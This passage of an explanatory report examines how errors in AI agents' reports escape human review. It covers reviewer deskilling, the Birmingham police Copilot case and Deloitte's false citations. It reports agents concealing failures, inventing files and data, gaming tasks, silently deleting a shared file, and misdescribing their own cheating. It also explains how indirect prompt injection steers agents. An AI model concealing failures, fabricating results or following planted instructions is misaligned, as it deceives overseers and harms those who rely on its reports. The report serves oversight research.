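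Bodkin and colleagues quote similar reports from inside AI companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models do. An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realized they no longer knew what they had been doing. These are useful warnings from people who work with the strongest agents every day, but someone who has stopped reading code may not have lost the ability to do so.

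Researchers use "cognitive surrender" in two ways. Blanchard and colleagues use it for a possible result of relying on AI over a long time, which is that people let the system judge whether their thinking is sound. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use it for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, which can happen the first time someone uses it. In their three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect.

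Because the study compared participants with unaided people, it is good evidence that wrong advice did harm, but not that participants lost skill. They did worse with a wrong chatbot than they probably would have alone, yet they might have solved the next puzzle without it. The difference matters to an organization because a reviewer who still has the skill may only need a reason to use it, while one who has lost it needs practice.

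### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears away the abilities it requires, or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer." A person has to stay alert, know the subject and think critically to oversee an agent well, but she gets less practice at all of this when the agent does most of the work. As her skills decline, she finds it harder to judge the agent's work and becomes more likely to depend on it.

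Bainbridge had already described part of this in control rooms, where operators lost the skills they needed to take over. Mitchell and colleagues extend the account to judgment and to people who never did the task themselves. They also emphasize that the decline can affect experts, for instance when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that these effects are modest and temporary, and that people may learn to work with agents just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize, often while following a plan with many steps. They also note that a growing number of people report trouble staying engaged, and that brain recordings showed less connectivity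 when people wrote essays with a language model. They doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects.

The first reply works better for agents that act than for agents that write reports. A manager with a finished budget is evaluating a result, much as she would evaluate a web page, and nothing happens until she signs. Her job is harder than judging a web page because of the amount of hidden work behind the report. The second reply relies on self-reports and on brain activity during a task, neither of which shows that people had lost an ability they used to have. The colonoscopy study would be stronger support, despite its limits.

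Some evidence also suggests that people adapt. The programmers in the Python experiment fixed more silent errors after seeing which ones they had missed, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Projects have also been reviewing a growing share of agents' pull requests. But people in the Python experiment who had more experience with AI agents were no better at catching errors. People may need feedback, not just experience, to improve. A manager who never finds out that the team was counted twice can't learn from missing it, however many budgets she reviews.

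Mitchell and colleagues describe another risk that feedback to the reviewer might not remove. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If a tired manager approves confident, easily skimmed summaries more readily than reports that clearly state what is uncertain, and developers count her approval as success, later agents may produce more of those summaries. Agents would then get better at winning approval as reviewers became less demanding. The idea that these two trends could reinforce each other is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment that measures the effect.

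## How false or manipulated content gets into an agent's report

In most of the review experiments, researchers chose the errors and where to put them. In ordinary work, errors enter at particular steps of an agent's task, and many leave no trace in the text the reviewer reads.

### From request to report

Suppose the manager asks an agent how much the department's main supplier will raise its prices next year. The agent searches the web and the department's files for price lists and reads a few of them. It may run a program to calculate an average, or ask a second agent to summarize a long contract. It then combines the results, perhaps assuming that the department will buy the same quantities as this year. It may also consult its memory, the notes it saved during earlier tasks. Finally, it reports to the manager, in one paragraph, that prices will rise by 3%.

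Each step can go wrong. The search may find last year's list, the program may have a bug, and the second agent may misread the contract. The assumption about quantities may be out of date, or a saved note may preserve an old mistake. Even if everything else is right, the summary may leave out that the supplier called its prices provisional. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that carry out and write up research, points out that each stage works from the output of the one before. A mistake can therefore appear consistently throughout a document, and the consistency makes the document look sound.

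The sentence about 3% could be wrong for three different reasons, and the manager would read the same sentence in each case. The agent may have mistaken last year's list for this year's. This is an honest error, because the report matches the record of what the agent did, but the record contains a mistake. Or the new list may have failed to open, and the agent guessed 3% without mentioning the failure. This is misreporting, because the report doesn't match the record. Or an outsider may have manipulated the agent, for example if the supplier put text on its website to make AI agents play down the increase.

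### When a tool returns something wrong

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to wrong results from their tools. The researchers gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a second agent that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. The tools worked normally, but before the agent saw each result, the researchers changed the part that mattered for the answer.

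Researchers took 418 factual questions and replaced the right answer wherever it appeared in the search results. The replacement was usually easy to confuse with the right answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In the summaries, they replaced a headline claim with a false one. They multiplied or divided the program's numbers by up to two, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

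The table gives the average share of cases in which the agent's final answer contained the wrong content. The last column counts only questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Wrong content passed on | Passed on when the model knew better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second agent's summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

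Agents were better at rejecting absurd results, but not perfect. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, they still passed it on 12.6% of the time. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, passed on about half of the plausible wrong answers in a smaller set of searches. (Newer models have since replaced them.)

The 68% probably makes the agents' judgment look worse than it was. An agent searches because its own knowledge may be out of date, and if all the results name the same chancellor, believing them is reasonable. The experiment also can't show how often real tools are wrong, because the researchers corrupted the results on purpose.

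Only 4.2% of the search and code answers that contained wrong content included a warning about a conflict, and most of those warnings came from one model. Yet many agents had apparently noticed a problem. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models, which mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code runs in which they passed on a wrong number. In most of those runs, the reasoning also contained the correct value. The original error came from a tool, but leaving a recorded doubt out of the answer is closer to misreporting and harder to excuse.

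Six models passed on the program's wrong output 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but 1.8% of the time when a user supplied it as part of the question. The two setups differed in other ways, such as whether the agent could run code itself. Still, an organization that tests a model by pasting false figures into a chat may greatly underestimate how often the model will pass on false figures when it works as an agent.

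Yang and colleagues then added one of three instructions to the request. The first was to compare results with what the agent already knew, the second was to verify conflicting results by using tools again, and the third was to disclose conflicts and explain the answer. The table shows how often six models passed on wrong content.

| Instruction | Web search | Second agent's summary | Running code |
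| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare looks best for searches and summaries, but it also made agents reject good results. Their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that if 10 of 1,000 searches returned something wrong, the instruction would prevent about one wrong answer and spoil about 33 right ones. It would prevent more errors than it caused only if nearly a third of the searches went wrong. The instruction to verify did not have this drawback, though it left most of the problem unsolved. The instruction to disclose may have helped more than it appears to in the table, because an agent that gave the wrong figure with a warning could still count as having passed it on.

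Labeling the search results as having low reliability didn't help much either. The models were told to take the label into account but still passed on the wrong answer 70.3% of the time.

### References and figures that don't check out

An agent can also invent references when it writes from the model's memory instead of from a source. Meng and colleagues audited 75 computer science papers, 15 from each of five AI research systems, and looked up every reference in scholarly databases. In the worst system's papers, 21% of the references matched no real publication. The researchers' own system, ScientistOne, had none among its 337 references. They also designed the audit, but the result is plausible because ScientistOne retrieves papers from databases and reads them before citing them.

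This part of the audit checked only whether each reference exists. If an agent cites a real market report for a forecast rise of 3%, but the report's forecast is 8%, the reference still passes. A low rate of invented references is therefore only a minimum requirement for accurate citation.

The audit also checked the papers' results and methods. When the researchers reran the submitted code for one system's papers, the main score matched the published one in only 42% of them. For the four systems other than ScientistOne, the described method matched the code in 20% to 80% of papers, depending on the system. An office analysis can have the same problems, since an agent can describe a calculation it never ran.

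### Agents that leave out their failures

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents report when they cannot do what someone asked. They borrowed the idea from research on employees who hide bad news from their bosses, and called it "agentic upward deception." By their definition, it occurs when

Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(record of the work, goal)

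where Φ is 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it looks like a failure. The inequality holds only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. Nothing in the definition requires an intention to deceive. *DecepEval* (2026), a newer set of tests for agents that invent tool results or conceal errors, uses a narrower definition, in which the agent misrepresents the situation in pursuit of its objectives.

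The researchers tested 11 models on 200 tasks that ordinary faults made impossible to complete as requested. Another AI model judged the answers.

| Fault | What the agent did without saying so | Average | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File reader broken | Answered anyway | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacked the information | Answered anyway | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
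| No tool for downloading the file | Invented the file | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| Requested file did not exist | Invented the file | 45.0% | 0–70% |

In some runs, the agent's log showed that it had found no value, but its answer gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. In the worst runs, the agent itself wrote a medical record or policy report, saved it under the requested file name, and analyzed it as though it were a downloaded file. A reviewer who checked the analysis against that file would find that everything matched.

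All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe today's agents, but the faults in the tests are the sort that any office has. The tests also showed that the request itself can make agents less likely to report a failure. Many tasks demanded a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When the researchers removed that demand for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5%, and from 87.5% to 52.5%. A budget template that has a box for the price increase but nowhere to write "the price list wouldn't open" may discourage reporting in the same way.

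Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, reducing concealment in the same three models from 64–83% to 25–50%. When the requested file didn't exist, GPT-5 often created one, but it always said that the content was synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest. They think OpenAI's specific work on deception probably explains this.

Agents that carry out whole research projects also fill gaps with invented data. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to compare 6,978 figures and other claims in 144 AI-written papers with the code behind them. The agent confirmed half of the claims, classed 21.2% as fabricated and could not settle the rest. In a sample of 30 papers, human experts agreed with the agent on 142 of the 144 claims it had flagged as fabricated.

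"Fabricated" here means that the paper doesn't match the code, the data or the results, so the 21.2% includes bugs and wrongly implemented formulas. Other cases are harder to explain as mistakes. Of the 99 mismatches involving data, 64.6% came from using made-up data where the paper described real data. One paper claimed that its method beat others by 15% to 30% on real datasets. The code contained no such comparison, only scores typed in by hand and a comment, omitted from the paper, describing the data as synthetic and for demonstration.

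The rate of fabrication varied widely between systems. In papers from FARS, a research system from 2026, only 0.4% of the claims were fabricated, though 10% of the papers contained at least one fabricated claim. Papers that people had helped to produce had the worst results. Of 54 submissions to a 2025 conference for AI-written research, about 70% contained a fabrication, as did 59.3% of the accepted papers. Human involvement evidently didn't guarantee that anyone checked the text against the code.

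### How often agents cheat

An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut and then presents the result as finished work is misreporting as well as cheating, because it has left out something important. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The company tested agents running on 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, and averaged the share of runs in which they cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

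Gray Swan counted three things as cheating: tampering with whatever scored the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Not every cheat puts a false statement into a report, so a cheating rate of 0.8% doesn't mean that 99.2% of the agent's reports are truthful.

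The margins of error are wide enough that small differences between the leading models mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for the margins of error to explain. An organization that switches models may get an agent that behaves very differently, even if its reports read much the same.

Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable test. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes cybersecurity tests in which a model counted as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or left the permitted area. An automated monitor checked the models' reasoning and actions, and it may have missed some cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated, and when the institute asked them about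 it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Cheating can also spread through a record that agents share. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's submitted work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated later on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. If an organization lets agents learn from a folder of past reports, marking a bad report "rejected" may not stop them from copying it.

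### Text that outsiders plant

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that puts instructions into content an agent retrieves, such as a web page, a document or a tool result. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat only some of that text as instructions, but this training doesn't always work. A sentence in a supplier's email can therefore influence the agent as if the user had written it. The agent might then leave out a competitor's lower price or recommend renewing the supplier's contract.

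An outsider can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, by publishing false information where the agent is likely to find it. In the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, agents passed on 68% of the plausible falsehoods, but the researchers controlled all the search results. An outsider usually controls only a page or two, and other pages may contradict them.

Memory can make either kind of manipulation last longer. If an agent saves a note based on a planted page, it may use the note months later in a report on something else. By then the note looks like the agent's own earlier finding, and the page may no longer exist.

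*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The flaw let planted content extract an organization's data without the user doing anything. EchoLeak allowed data theft rather than slanted summaries, but it shows that outside text could take control of an assistant that people used for office work. A slanted recommendation would be harder to discover than stolen data because it would look like any other recommendation.

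Current models resist most planted instructions in tests. Cross reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for resisting them and 99.99% for resisting direct attacks. At a rate of 97.13%, about 29 of every 1,000 planted attacks like those in the test would succeed. An attacker who can keep trying different versions may succeed more often than that, and may need to succeed only once.

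Other models are much more vulnerable. Faisal writes that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts" in Gray Swan's tests. No whole number of successes out of 15 gives 94.3%, so the figure probably means that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 17% chance. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant in the same test, although they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a model that seldom cheats isn't necessarily hard to manipulate.

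These success rates may be a poor guide to how often attacks slant an agent's advice. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses realistic business tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, but it looks for consequences such as data theft, ransomware and unauthorized changes to systems. A test can automatically confirm that a file was sent outside the organization, but confirming that planted text changed a trading recommendation requires knowing what the agent would have recommended without it.

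### Why the reader can't see any of this

The evidence for all of these problems is in the record of the agent's work, which includes the pages it read, the error messages it received and the calculations it ran. The reader of the final report usually sees none of that. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the makers of 24 research systems had published. The makers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the records or settings needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A reviewer can't tell from the code alone what a system did in a particular run.

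Part of the record may never reach the agent that writes the report. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents working together may fail to share or ask for information they need. An agent that delegates reading relies on another's account, much as the manager does. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a main agent answered questions about a long document using a second agent's account of it. When the researchers put a false claim into that account, the main agent's answer repeated it 94.7% of the time.

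Opening the sources catches only some errors. The manager would probably notice last year's date on the price list. But she would learn nothing from opening a price list the agent had written itself, and she may not be able to see text planted on the supplier's website when she visits the page. If the agent guessed after a file failed to open, the only sign may be one line in a log she doesn't know exists.

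## How an unchecked error becomes an organization's decision

When the first reader doesn't catch a false statement, it often ends up in another document. For example, an analyst copies an agent's estimate of a 3% price rise into a budget, the finance director quotes the budget in a board paper, and the board signs a contract. Several people have read the figure, but perhaps none has checked it against the price list.

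In 2025, police in Birmingham, England, repeated a claim that Microsoft Copilot had invented about a football match. Two parliamentary hearings, an inspection and the force's own letters document the case unusually well, showing who handled the claim and when. Copilot served only as an assistant, answering a staff member's question, and people did everything else. The case is good evidence of what an organization can do with a false claim, but it can't show how often agents make things up.

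### A match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council's safety advisory group, which included the police and other bodies, had to advise on conditions for the match. West Midlands Police gave the group its assessment of the risks. The force ran its planning through a gold commander for strategy, a silver commander for tactics, and several bronze commanders for particular parts of the operation.

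One routine question was what had happened when Maccabi last played in Britain. On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager asked Copilot and emailed the answer to the silver commander, who noted it in his plan. The intelligence manager repeated it at the first gold meeting on 17 September, and on 23 October it went into a written report for the safety advisory group. Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, later gave these dates to Parliament.

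In that report, the silver commander stated as fact that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) confirmed that the two clubs had played no such match. Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate, published these preliminary findings as a letter to the Home Secretary.

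The intelligence manager knew that the answer came from Copilot, and so was in the best position to catch the error. Police witnesses explained in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the national database football officers use held nothing about Maccabi playing in Britain. Maccabi had played there years earlier, but no one had recorded any incidents. Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, suggested that this was the answer the police needed. The empty record was a warning sign, but staff treated it as a gap to fill. A dedicated football officer also searched Google, so at least two people looked for the missing match.

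Karen Bradley, the committee's chair, told the Commons on 26 February 2026 that a phone call to London's Metropolitan Police would have exposed the error (Hansard, 2026). A check lasting a few minutes would have been worthwhile before such an unusual decision, so accepting the match without one was over-reliance in the strict sense.

The silver commander had less information. Guildford's letter doesn't indicate whether the email named Copilot as the source. If it didn't, he had only a specific, plausible answer from a colleague whose job was to supply such answers. He could still have asked where it came from during the almost seven weeks before he put it in the report. The people at the gold meeting could also have asked.

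The force also had an intelligence bronze commander, whose role was to collect and assess intelligence for the operation. Cooke found that this officer had no part in preparing the report, and that some of its contents had bypassed the force's intelligence structure. The most senior level of the force nevertheless approved it. An organization can have a competent checker and an approval procedure and still send out a document that the checker hasn't seen.

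The members of the safety advisory group were the last people who could have caught the error before using the report. They probably had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the match, though anyone who looked up West Ham's past results could have found the mistake. The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" members might place on it, and evidently expected the police to have checked it.

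### Whether the false match led to the ban

On 16 October, the safety advisory group decided to bar Maccabi's fans, a week before the police put the false match into their report. Cooke reviewed recordings of the police briefings to the group and found that that day's briefing did not mention the match, so the group seems to have made its original decision without hearing about it.

Some official accounts make the link sound more direct. Bradley told the Commons that the police had cited the match as one of the reasons for the ban. The police watchdog, the IOPC (Independent Office for Police Conduct), wrote in August 2026 that the report "underpinned" the decision. Those descriptions better fit the group's next meeting, on 24 October. The group met after public criticism for what the chair called a wholly fresh consideration, and it had the report as its written case.

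Other claims from Copilot may have mattered more. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) drew on confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024, came from a Copilot query. A letter that the gold commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban, contained some information from an AI search. The letter claimed that people had been thrown into the river and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities, but the committee doesn't identify which statements in the letter came from the search.

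Events in Amsterdam were central to the force's case. Its officers had planned to admit Maccabi's fans until a chief inspector spoke to Dutch commanders by video on 1 October. In a review, the UK Football Policing Unit described the information from that call as the "tipping point." Cooke compared the force's written claims with what Dutch police told his inspectors and with official Dutch reports.

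| Claim in the force's report | What Cooke found |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 police officers deployed | 1,200, according to Dutch police |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
| 500–600 fans tearing down Palestinian flags | Three recorded incidents involving flags |
| Serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, plus damage to other vehicles |
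| Several police officers injured | One officer with hearing loss |

Every error in the table makes the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse. If the errors had been random, some would probably have made the fans look better. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both the force's preference for a ban and how strongly it argued for one.

The force's choice of sources fits that explanation. It spoke to police in the Netherlands but not in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and with less trouble (Hansard, 2026, Commons debate of 14 January). The force also told the group far more about the danger from Maccabi's fans than about the danger to them. It had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" against the visitors but, according to Bradley, did not pass this on to the group.

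Confirmation bias doesn't explain how the false match got into the file. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who later became gold commander, told MPs that the force was still planning to receive the fans when it did the search, and the dates support him. Bias may help explain why nobody questioned the match later, once the force had decided on a ban and was assembling its reasons.

The match was at most one support among several, and probably a weak one. The sentence that Cooke quotes doesn't even mention any trouble at it. The police had real evidence of local tension, and they wanted to avoid a repeat of the disorder when Legia Warsaw's fans visited in 2023. The committee also could not rule out political influence, since councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group. The group would quite possibly have barred the fans if nobody had ever opened Copilot.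 (Maccabi did not take up their tickets in the end.)

Guildford told MPs that the false match had "no material impact" on the report. Kohler asked whether its inclusion pointed to something rotten in the way the force worked. Both could be right, because a claim can be unimportant to a decision and still be good evidence of how well people checked the rest of the document. If a match that a phone call could disprove stayed in the file for seven weeks, there was little reason to assume that anyone had tested the claims about Amsterdam, which were harder to check.

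### How the force came to deny using AI

Guildford gave Parliament two wrong explanations before the right one. On 1 December 2025, according to the House of Commons transcript, he accepted that the match was fictitious and blamed "social media scraping." When Kohler suggested that an AI search had produced it, Guildford replied, "No, not at all." On 6 January, he told the committee, "We do not use AI," and attributed the match to a Google search. O'Hara also told the committee that nobody had used AI.

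Guildford learned on 9 January that the intelligence manager had used Copilot. On 12 January he wrote to the committee to correct his evidence and apologize. In a letter published on 14 January, Cooke disclosed that someone else at the force had already told inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination."

The denials had spread in much the same way as the false match. At both hearings, Guildford introduced his explanation with "I am told." He had asked staff to review the report before the first hearing, and they established that the match was false, but he evidently didn't learn how it got into the report. The simplest check was to ask whoever first wrote it down, and he had five weeks between the hearings to do so. MPs had already raised the possibility of AI.

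The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not deliberately misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But staff had disclosed the use of AI within the force by then, so he should have known. The committee criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity." He has since retired. The IOPC is investigating him, three officers and a staff member, but has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer. One allegation is that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

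The force had not authorized Copilot. Bradley told the Commons that the force was still considering whether to allow AI. The lack of authorization may have made the error harder to trace, because someone who uses a forbidden tool has a reason not to name it. There is no direct evidence that this happened here, but it is a risk in any organization that bans AI without being able to enforce the ban. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's full report instead recommends quality checks on any AI-assisted intelligence, and guidance that members of advisory groups should declare when they have used AI.

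### How a claim loses its origin

People often copy a claim without its provenance, the record of where it came from and who or what has checked it. The intelligence manager knew that Copilot had supplied the West Ham match, but a reader of the silver commander's report saw only a statement about Maccabi's last visit, written as confidently as the true statements around it.

This can happen without any AI. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about how many officers four days of policing would require. The report presented it as the number actually deployed. Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers during the call, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Whichever explanation is right, readers could not have worked it out from the sentence in the report.

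The force also lost the best record of the call. The chief inspector took handwritten notes on 1 October, turned them into an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. When the Dutch police disputed the force's account, nobody could check the notes to see whether the chief inspector had misheard, the Dutch had changed their story, or someone had altered the claims afterwards. Cooke's inspectors could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said.

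Once a claim's origin is lost, each new reader has to judge it by who is repeating it. Someone who read "Copilot says they played West Ham" would have reason to check, whereas "West Midlands Police has established that they played West Ham" sounds as if the police have already checked, so the claim gains authority without any new evidence. Cooke thought the force presented its case so emphatically that the advisory group had little or no option but to accept it. He also noted the number and seniority of the police representatives at the group's meetings.

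People don't always accept false claims that an institution endorses. The community health workers in India rejected nearly all the wrong advice given in the health department's name, which they could compare with their official training. Members of the advisory group could also have compared the police account with the public record of the events in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee found that they didn't challenge the police enough, though it accepted that they would not have wanted to second-guess a partner's information.

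Readers can also mistake a person's confidence in an analysis for evidence that it has been checked. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, looked into the ban after the decision. Officers briefed him several times, and he read the UK Football Policing Unit's review, which Chief Constable Guildford said had supported the force's decisions. Foster told MPs that he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. Guildford was relying in turn on the chief inspector who had spoken to the Dutch. At the same hearing, Foster quoted at length from an official Dutch report that contradicted the force's account, so he had the evidence he needed but seems to have given more weight to Guildford's assurance.

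Shared responsibility makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else has checked. Foster wrote that the advisory group was accountable for the ban and that it was not a police decision. Guildford also told MPs that the group had made the decision. But the group relied heavily on the police for advice about public order, and the city council, which issued the safety certificate, was ultimately legally responsible for the ban. *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* records that the MP Valerie Vaz asked who had reviewed all the evidence and signed it off. The Home Secretary answered that the final decision on the police recommendation was the chief constable's, which doesn't show that he reviewed the evidence.

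After an organization adopts a claim, people use it for purposes its author never considered. One officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the silver commander's report, so the report's errors led to misleading public statements. A correction has to reach all of these later uses, and there may be no list of them.

An AI agent could obscure where a claim came from even earlier in the process. In Birmingham, at least one person knew which statement had come from Copilot. If an agent had compiled the whole risk report from a database, several websites and its own guesses, it might have put them all into uniform prose before anyone saw them. The silver commander would then have had no intelligence manager who could say where each statement came from.

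### Why three reviewers may be little better than one

Organizations often respond to an embarrassing error by adding another reviewer. Suppose three people check a report in turn, and each catches 60% of the errors that reach them. If they work independently, the share of errors that gets past all three is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

Now suppose the second and third reviewers trust the first and only skim the report, so that each catches 10% of the remaining errors. The share that gets through is

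0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 32.4%

Suppose three people review and sign a report, and each independently catches 60% of the errors. Together they miss 6.4%. If the second and third reviewers relax because someone has already checked the report, and each catches only 10%, the share missed rises to 32.4%, about five times as many errors and not much better than the 40% the first reviewer would miss alone. If the first reviewer also relaxes because two colleagues will check later, and catches only 10%, the three together miss 72.9%. The organization would then do better with one reviewer who knew that nobody else would check. Three equally careful reviewers must each catch at least about 26% of the errors to match one who catches 60%.

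These figures are invented, but later reviewers can behave this way without being lazy. The reviewer in the earlier cost example stops checking when fewer than about 4.2% of reports contain a material error. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its reports wrong, and the first reviewer catches 60% of those and has them corrected. About 2% of the reports that reach the second reviewer are then wrong, so if she has the same stake and costs as the first, her best choice is to sign without checking. But if the first reviewer didn't check, 5% are still wrong, and checking would have been worth the second reviewer's time.

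Social loafing is people's tendency to put in less effort on a shared task than they would alone. Experiments have found something like it when people monitor machines together. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a follow-up by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues to their flight simulator study, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce, and just as likely to follow its wrong directives. The crews should have done clearly better if each member had been as vigilant as someone working alone and the two had missed different events.

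Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested the explanation more directly by having some people check an automated process alone and others share that responsibility with a partner. People with a partner checked the process less often, and adding a second person did not clearly improve the detection of failures.

People can also look at something without paying full attention to it. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects on images of circuit boards, half of them after a robot had inspected the boards. Of the five defects the robot missed late in the task, people working after it found about 3.3 on average, compared with about 4.2 for people working alone. Yet the two groups searched for about as long and covered about as much of the boards. The study was small and the partner was a machine, but it suggests that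 loafing, like the failed reviews in the Python experiment, can be hard to detect by observing reviewers.

A second review can still be useful. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists who checked a colleague's or an AI's marks on mammograms overturned about 48% of the wrong first readings. If the second and third reviewers of a report did as well, about 10.8% of errors would get through, which is much closer to 6.4% than to 32.4%. But those radiologists knew that their task was to correct someone's reading of a particular image, while a manager who receives a budget with two signatures may think her task is to approve it.

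Reviewers can also fail together without any loafing. Suppose that 30% of errors can't be detected by reading the report, such as a plausible salary total that only the payroll records would expose, and that each reviewer catches six-sevenths of the rest. Each still catches 60% of all errors, because 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. But even if all three work hard and never see one another's comments, the share that gets through is

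0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ = 30.2%

That is almost the same result as in the example with two reviewers who skim, so an organization that saw only how many errors got through couldn't tell which problem it had. Urging the reviewers to concentrate might help if they were skimming, but here it would achieve almost nothing. Instead, one of them would need to open the payroll records. The advisory group had a similar problem, because nearly everything its members heard about Maccabi's fans came from the police.

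### False references in reports for governments

Other public cases involve reports that governments paid for or published. The federal employment department paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review an automated system for penalizing jobseekers. The 2025 report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem when the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of.

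Deloitte issued a corrected version of its report and repaid part of its fee. It disclosed that it had used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but outsiders had to infer that AI had caused the errors. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

In November 2025, The Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, reported at least four false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the provincial government. The plan cost nearly C$1.6 million. Some of the citations credited real researchers with papers they hadn't written. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said that it had not used AI to write the plan but had used it selectively to support a small number of citations. The plan was meant to guide decisions about recruiting and keeping health workers, but nobody has shown that any particular decision depended on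 the false citations.

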